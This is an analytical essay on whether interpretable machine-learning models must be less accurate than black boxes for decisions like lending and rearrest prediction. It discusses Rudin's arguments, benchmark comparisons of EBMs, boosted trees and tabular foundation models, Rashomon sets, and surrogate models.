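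- **Wrong data.** The lender's file may contain a missed payment by someone else with the same name. If correcting it changes the outcome, the applicant has a strong case.
- **Missing data.** The applicant may be able to prove something relevant that the model never considered.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** If 30 of 100 models from the same training process would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse, at least 30 of the 100 must be wrong.

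The last of these is weaker than the others. A randomly chosen model has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant, but that figure applies only before anyone knows what the model decides. If refusal is the correct decision, all 70 models that refuse are correct, including the lender's. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to review the case, but it does not show that the refusal was a mistake.

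*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also criticizes counterfactuals as an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. A counterfactual lists only the entries that would have to change to reverse the decision, so a wrong entry elsewhere in the file can go unnoticed. The paper proposes letting people test a limited number of their own changes on the model, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same.

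Some argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to query the model that assessed them, although they concede that this could be costly for lenders and expose trade secrets. The EU Court of Justice has suggested telling applicants how a variation in their data would have changed the result. This helps only partly, because the lender chooses which variation to report. With a few queries of their own, applicants could check the entries they doubt.

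## Must an interpretable model be less accurate than a black box?

A lender could avoid most of the problems with SHAP, LIME and surrogate trees by choosing a model that people can read. Many developers don't, because they expect a readable model to be less accurate. On tabular data with meaningful features, the best additive models are usually almost as accurate as boosted trees. Short trees and linear formulas are sometimes much less accurate, and a new kind of neural network has recently outperformed all of these models.

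### Rudin's case against the trade-off

DARPA announced its explainable AI programme with a chart on which learning methods become less accurate as they become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the curve was not drawn from data. Its axes have no units, and it is unclear which algorithms would reproduce it. Comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would not be a fair test of whether interpretability reduces accuracy. These are good reasons to ignore the chart, but they don't show that the trade-off is a myth, a claim Rudin supports mainly with examples.

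Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records were messy and included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s. When the data were left unchanged, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team correct problems in the data and drop false assumptions about it, which improved performance significantly. The team's most accurate predictors were sparse models with meaningful features.

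This is good evidence that readability can help accuracy when the data need repair. It is weaker evidence about which kind of model is more accurate after the repair, since a team could use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result.

Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
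2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list in under a minute. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list's rates of true and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs.

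But COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret model was no more accurate, but it doesn't rule out that a complex one could be. The studies Rudin cites alongside it are more relevant because they found that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict rearrest about equally well.

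Rearrest is also hard to predict. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid in which tools for predicting it were no more accurate than people without expertise. When the features are only weakly predictive of the outcome, all reasonable methods soon reach the same limit on accuracy.

Suppose the loan model's formula gives each applicant's true probability of repaying, and we predict repayment whenever it is more likely than default.

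| Model | Leaves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone defaults | 1 | 60% |
| Split on steady income | 2 | 75% |
| Split on steady income, then on missed payments | 3 | 80% |
| Any other model that uses these features | any number | at most 80% |

A neural network with a million parameters could not be more accurate than the three-leaf tree, because the tree's remaining errors come from chance events that the features do not record.

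CORELS and related algorithms choose a model by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × size

where size is the number of rules or leaves, and λ is the accuracy the user would give up to remove one of them. At λ = 0.01, the three trees in the table score 0.41, 0.27 and 0.23, so the algorithm picks the tree with three leaves. At λ = 0.06 they score 0.46, 0.37 and 0.38, so it picks the tree with two and loses five points of accuracy. Rudin is right that anyone can create a trade-off in this way, by cutting a model down until it gets worse. What matters is how accurate the best model is that a person can still read.

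Rudin also cites a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an additive model that needed no separate explanation won one of the prizes. According to Rudin, interpretable models did as well as explained black boxes on these data.

Rudin concludes from such cases that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, after good preprocessing. This claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. Rudin allows that some applications may need a black box, but had not come across one in high-stakes work. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, go further and say that one can nearly always find an accurate and interpretable model, even in place of a deep network.

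### What recent benchmarks show

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand, made more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap can still matter, and both kinds of model have improved since Hand's work.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) does best among readable models in recent comparisons. This additive model builds a curve for each feature from many small trees, and it can add terms for some pairs of features. A single such term, for steady income and missed payments, would represent the interaction in the loan formula.

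*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares EBMs with boosted trees, neural networks and other methods on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It tests up to 200 settings for most methods. The table shows the AUC on seven of the yes/no datasets for a linear model, an EBM, the boosted-tree method LightGBM and TabICL. TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many other tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

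| Dataset | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| Customers leaving a company | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.924 |
| Software defects | 0.724 | 0.734 | 0.751 | 0.776 |
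| Use of coupons by drivers | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.846 |

Across 19 of the benchmark's yes/no datasets, the EBM's AUC was on average 0.004 lower than LightGBM's, with a median gap of 0.002. The EBM's results ranged from 0.037 worse to 0.010 better, and were within 0.010 of LightGBM's on 17 datasets. The gap of 0.010 on German credit is only half the typical variation between test splits. The linear model trailed LightGBM by 0.029 on average and by more than 0.10 on two datasets, so the choice of readable model makes a large difference.

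Coupon use and software defects are the exceptions, probably in part because of the EBM's restricted form. Selbæk and Hammer found a larger average gap with an additive model that had no terms for pairs of features, and attributed it to interactions between features. An EBM includes some pairs, but it cannot represent an effect that depends on three or more features at once. The gap can also be larger when the task is to predict a number instead of a class. On a protein dataset, the EBM's typical error was 25% higher than LightGBM's.

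Developers keep adding methods to TabArena. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the leaderboard as of 31 October 2026, with 99 entries. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, so a method with a 400-point lead over another should do better on ten datasets for every one on which it does worse.

| Method | Elo | Expected share of datasets on which the EBM does better | How much lower the best method's error is, on average |
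|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2% | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 29% | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 61% | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 82% | 33.8% |

Elo counts only wins, so LightGBM's lead looks larger here than in the AUC figures. The last column measures the size of the differences but exaggerates them on easy datasets. On an airline passenger dataset, for example, the EBM had an AUC of 0.986 and LightGBM had 0.995. LightGBM's error was therefore 64% lower, although the AUCs differed by only 0.009.

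The EBM has fallen much further behind the best black box. In the 2025 leaderboard, the top method had a rating of 1,569 and the EBM 1,292, so the EBM would have been expected to beat it on about 17% of datasets, compared with 2% now. Rudin's claim still looks broadly right when the black box is a boosted tree, but foundation models now outperform boosted trees too.

Some studies find no gap. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. The EBM had the best average rank, 2.75, just ahead of LightGBM at 2.80 and XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, at 3.20. However, 16 of the datasets were synthetic, and the EBM had a clearer lead on those. On the 2026 leaderboard, the EBM and LightGBM have almost the same rating with default settings (1,192 and 1,184), but LightGBM gains much more from tuning.

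For a single application, researchers can test whether the accuracy gap is small enough to ignore. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* set a margin of 0.005 AUC in advance. On a test set of 88,413 people, the EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for the boosted-tree method CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL. Both differences were well within the margin. The EBM took a tenth of a second to generate predictions for everyone, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

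Simpler models give more mixed results. On the seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), the better of logistic regression and a decision tree scored an average of 0.06 lower than the best black box on macro F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes. The gap was 0.015 on one dataset and 0.19 on another.

Developers also can't easily tell in advance which readable model to use. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested seven readable classifiers on 79 datasets, without a black box for comparison. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the others overlapped so much that no stable ranking emerged. Dataset characteristics such as the number of features or the balance of the classes did not reliably predict which method would be most accurate. A poor result from one decision tree therefore does not show that a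 black box is necessary.

### Can people read the winners?

The EBMs in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* averaged 2,278 components on real data. The paper's own compact models had between 94 and 140, but their AUC was on average 0.006 to 0.014 lower than that of the leading methods. On this evidence, a short model is slightly less accurate than a longer one that is readable only in principle.

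An EBM is easier to read than its number of components implies, because a reader sees curves, not the individual steps. With 20 features, an EBM without pairs is a set of 20 graphs. To explain one prediction, we read one value off each graph and add them up. This explanation is exact and needs no sampling or invented applicants. But nobody can hold 20 graphs in mind and say what the model will do in general, as they could with the three rules for rearrest. Rudin suggests that people can handle about seven items at once.

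Another difficulty is that TabArena's score for the EBM belongs to an ensemble, because by default Erickson and colleagues train eight copies of a model on different parts of the data and average their outputs. The average is still a single additive model if it is taken over log-odds, though it may contain every pair of features that any copy used, but it is no longer additive if it is taken over probabilities.

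Trees can also grow too large for people to read. Billa and colleagues limited theirs to a depth of six, which allows up to 64 leaves, because deeper trees would have had hundreds or thousands of nodes. They also tested GOSDT, which searches for the best sparse tree. Its trees were much smaller than greedily grown ones and predicted almost as well, but took about a hundred times longer to train.

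A readable model can still use the wrong features. An EBM trained on the loan data might attribute half of steady income's effect to home ownership, because the two features have the same value for every past applicant. But the lender would see a curve for home ownership and could remove it, whereas a black box might use the feature without the lender noticing.

### Why accurate simple models may exist

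Rudin offers a general reason to expect good simple models in many fields. For most datasets there are many different models that predict almost equally well, a phenomenon that the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001. The Rashomon set contains every model in some large class whose error is at most a small amount ε above that of the best one:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

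With ε = 0.05, the Rashomon set for the loan data contains the tree that splits on income and then missed payments, the tree that splits on income alone, and the versions of both that use home ownership instead. Rudin argues that a large and varied Rashomon set probably contains a simple model too.

This argument makes an accurate simple model likely only if simple models are spread widely enough among the other models in the class, and nobody can assume that for a new dataset. Suppose 1% of all the models in the class are accurate enough to be in the Rashomon set, and the class includes 300 simple models. If these were like random draws from the class, the chance that none of them was accurate enough would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But simple models resemble one another, so they may all miss the same pattern. Rudin presents the argument as a theory that may or may not hold.

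A small decision tree can be much less accurate than a black box on some problems. Suppose an outcome depends on ten yes/no features and is positive whenever an odd number of them are "yes". Knowing nine of the features doesn't help at all, so a decision tree needs all 1,024 leaves to get every case right, and one with 50 leaves does little better than guessing. A neural network could learn the pattern from enough data. But the rule is simple to state in English, and another kind of readable model could express it, so the failure is partly due to using a tree.

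Similar performance across different algorithms is a rough sign of a large Rashomon set. On the home-equity data in TabArena, six tuned black boxes had AUCs between 0.792 and 0.799, and the EBM matched the best of them. On the coupon data, the black boxes ranged from 0.817 to 0.851, and the EBM scored only 0.807. But the sign is not reliable, because on the bankruptcy data the black boxes varied just as widely, from 0.935 to 0.969, and the EBM still reached 0.962.

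Simple models also have an advantage when data are scarce, because there are fewer of them and so fewer ways to fit the training data by luck. Rudin and Carlson explain this with a standard theorem, the Occam's razor bound. For a class of |F| models and n training cases, it holds for every model in the class with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

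There are 6,080 ways to draw and label a tree with three leaves on 20 yes/no features. With 1,000 training cases and 95% confidence, the true error of any such tree is at most 7.7 percentage points above its training error. For a class of 10¹⁰⁰ models, the margin is 34 points. These margins are upper limits, and large models often generalise far better than the bound guarantees. The bound explains why a simple model can compete on a small dataset, but it doesn't show that the simple model will be more accurate.

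Even when an accurate simple model exists, finding it is often computationally hard. But according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, better algorithms and hardware have made the leading programs for one broad class of such problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

### Images and text

These benchmarks don't settle the question for photographs, sound or free text. Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets that come from images or other non-tabular sources when it was unclear whether tabular methods were a reasonable choice. A short rule can refer to the income entry on a loan application, but a rule that uses only a few of the millions of pixels in a photograph would be neither accurate nor informative, because no pixel means anything alone.

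Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large lead in computer vision, but argues that part of a deep network can be interpretable. A prototype network, for example, learns typical parts of the training images, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. To classify a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the photograph resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities. A viewer can see which parts it matched with which prototypes, and these matches determine the prediction. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from.

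This is a real improvement on a separate explanation, but it reveals much less than a readable decision tree does. Many layers of an ordinary neural network still compute the similarities, so the viewer learns that the network rated two heads as similar, but not why.

### Copying a black box or learning from the data

A developer who wants a simple model can train it on the true outcomes or on a black box's predictions. The predictions may be easier to learn from because they contain less random variation. Of 100 applicants who each have a 90% chance of repaying, about ten will default, and a small tree trained on the outcomes may fit a false pattern to some of these defaults. A good black box gives all 100 a score near 0.90. But a tree trained on the black box's scores also learns its mistakes.

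*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a model can closely imitate a black box yet lose its accuracy advantage over simpler models. The experiments all use regression, which predicts numbers rather than classes. On medical insurance data, a neural network explained 87% of the variation in true costs, and a linear model trained on the same costs explained 78%. Eshbaugh then trained another linear model to imitate the network. It reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but explained only 67% of the variation in true costs, less than the linear model trained directly on those costs.

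The direction of this result is believable, but its size is puzzling. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same cases, the drop from 78% to 67% would mean that most of the network's error was a linear function of the features. A linear correction would then raise the network from 87% to about 98%. It seems more likely that some of the drop comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate or from differences between the training and test data.

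A second experiment used Californian house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and also tested them on the lowest and highest tenths.

| Income range | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

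The surrogate was equally faithful to the network at middle and top incomes, but it was much less accurate than the network in the middle and more accurate at the top. The network had learned a pattern that did not hold for the highest incomes, so the surrogate was more accurate there because it departed from that pattern. A user could not have determined from fidelity alone which model to trust.

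Other studies favour deriving the interpretable model from a black box. TREPAN's trees, which imitated neural networks, predicted true outcomes better than trees trained directly on the outcomes. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) extracted sets of 5 to 30 rules from boosted trees. The rule sets consistently outperformed both models of the same size that two other methods built directly from the data and trees trained to imitate the ensemble.

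The results are compatible because the models differ in what they can represent. A linear surrogate cannot represent the curves and interactions that make a network more accurate, but a rule or a tree can represent some of them. Developers can train a simple model both ways and keep the version that better predicts true outcomes in held-out data.

### When a black box is worth keeping

Small gains in accuracy can matter when there are many decisions. If a black box is half a percentage point more accurate than a readable model, a lender using it makes 5,000 fewer mistakes per million applications. In medicine, a difference of that size could justify a model that nobody can read. The gains from foundation models are sometimes much larger. For the software defects, the AUC rose from 0.734 to 0.776.

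But a gain in accuracy on a test set may not carry over to actual use. Rudin notes that people make typing errors when they fill in the COMPAS survey. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of surveys with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of surveys with three entries. A single wrong entry among 130 may have little effect on the score, but it is much harder to find than one among three.

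Explanations can also improve a black box by exposing its flaws, as LIME's did with the newsgroup classifier. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment, not the patient. Such a network may do worse in a hospital with different machines. Rudin says an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem. The New York project shows that readable models can serve the same purpose, so this is a reason to inspect a model but not necessarily to prefer a black box.

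A compromise is to use a readable model for the easy cases only. A lender could refuse everyone without a steady income by a published rule and send the rest to a black box. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) fits a tree and hands the cases in its weakest leaves to a black box. The paper compared this with a 2024 method by Frost and colleagues that defers every case not covered by a list of rules. On 13 datasets, it found no evidence that either method was more accurate when the readable part of each handled the same share of cases. The drawback of this compromise is that the black box decides the hardest cases, where people may most want an explanation.

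Rudin would put the burden of proof on whoever wants the black box. Her stronger proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because the accuracy gap between the two kinds of model varies so much across datasets that organisations have to measure it each time. An organisation could still comply by reporting a badly tuned decision tree, so it would need to report results for several interpretable models, including an additive one, and state how much effort it put into each.
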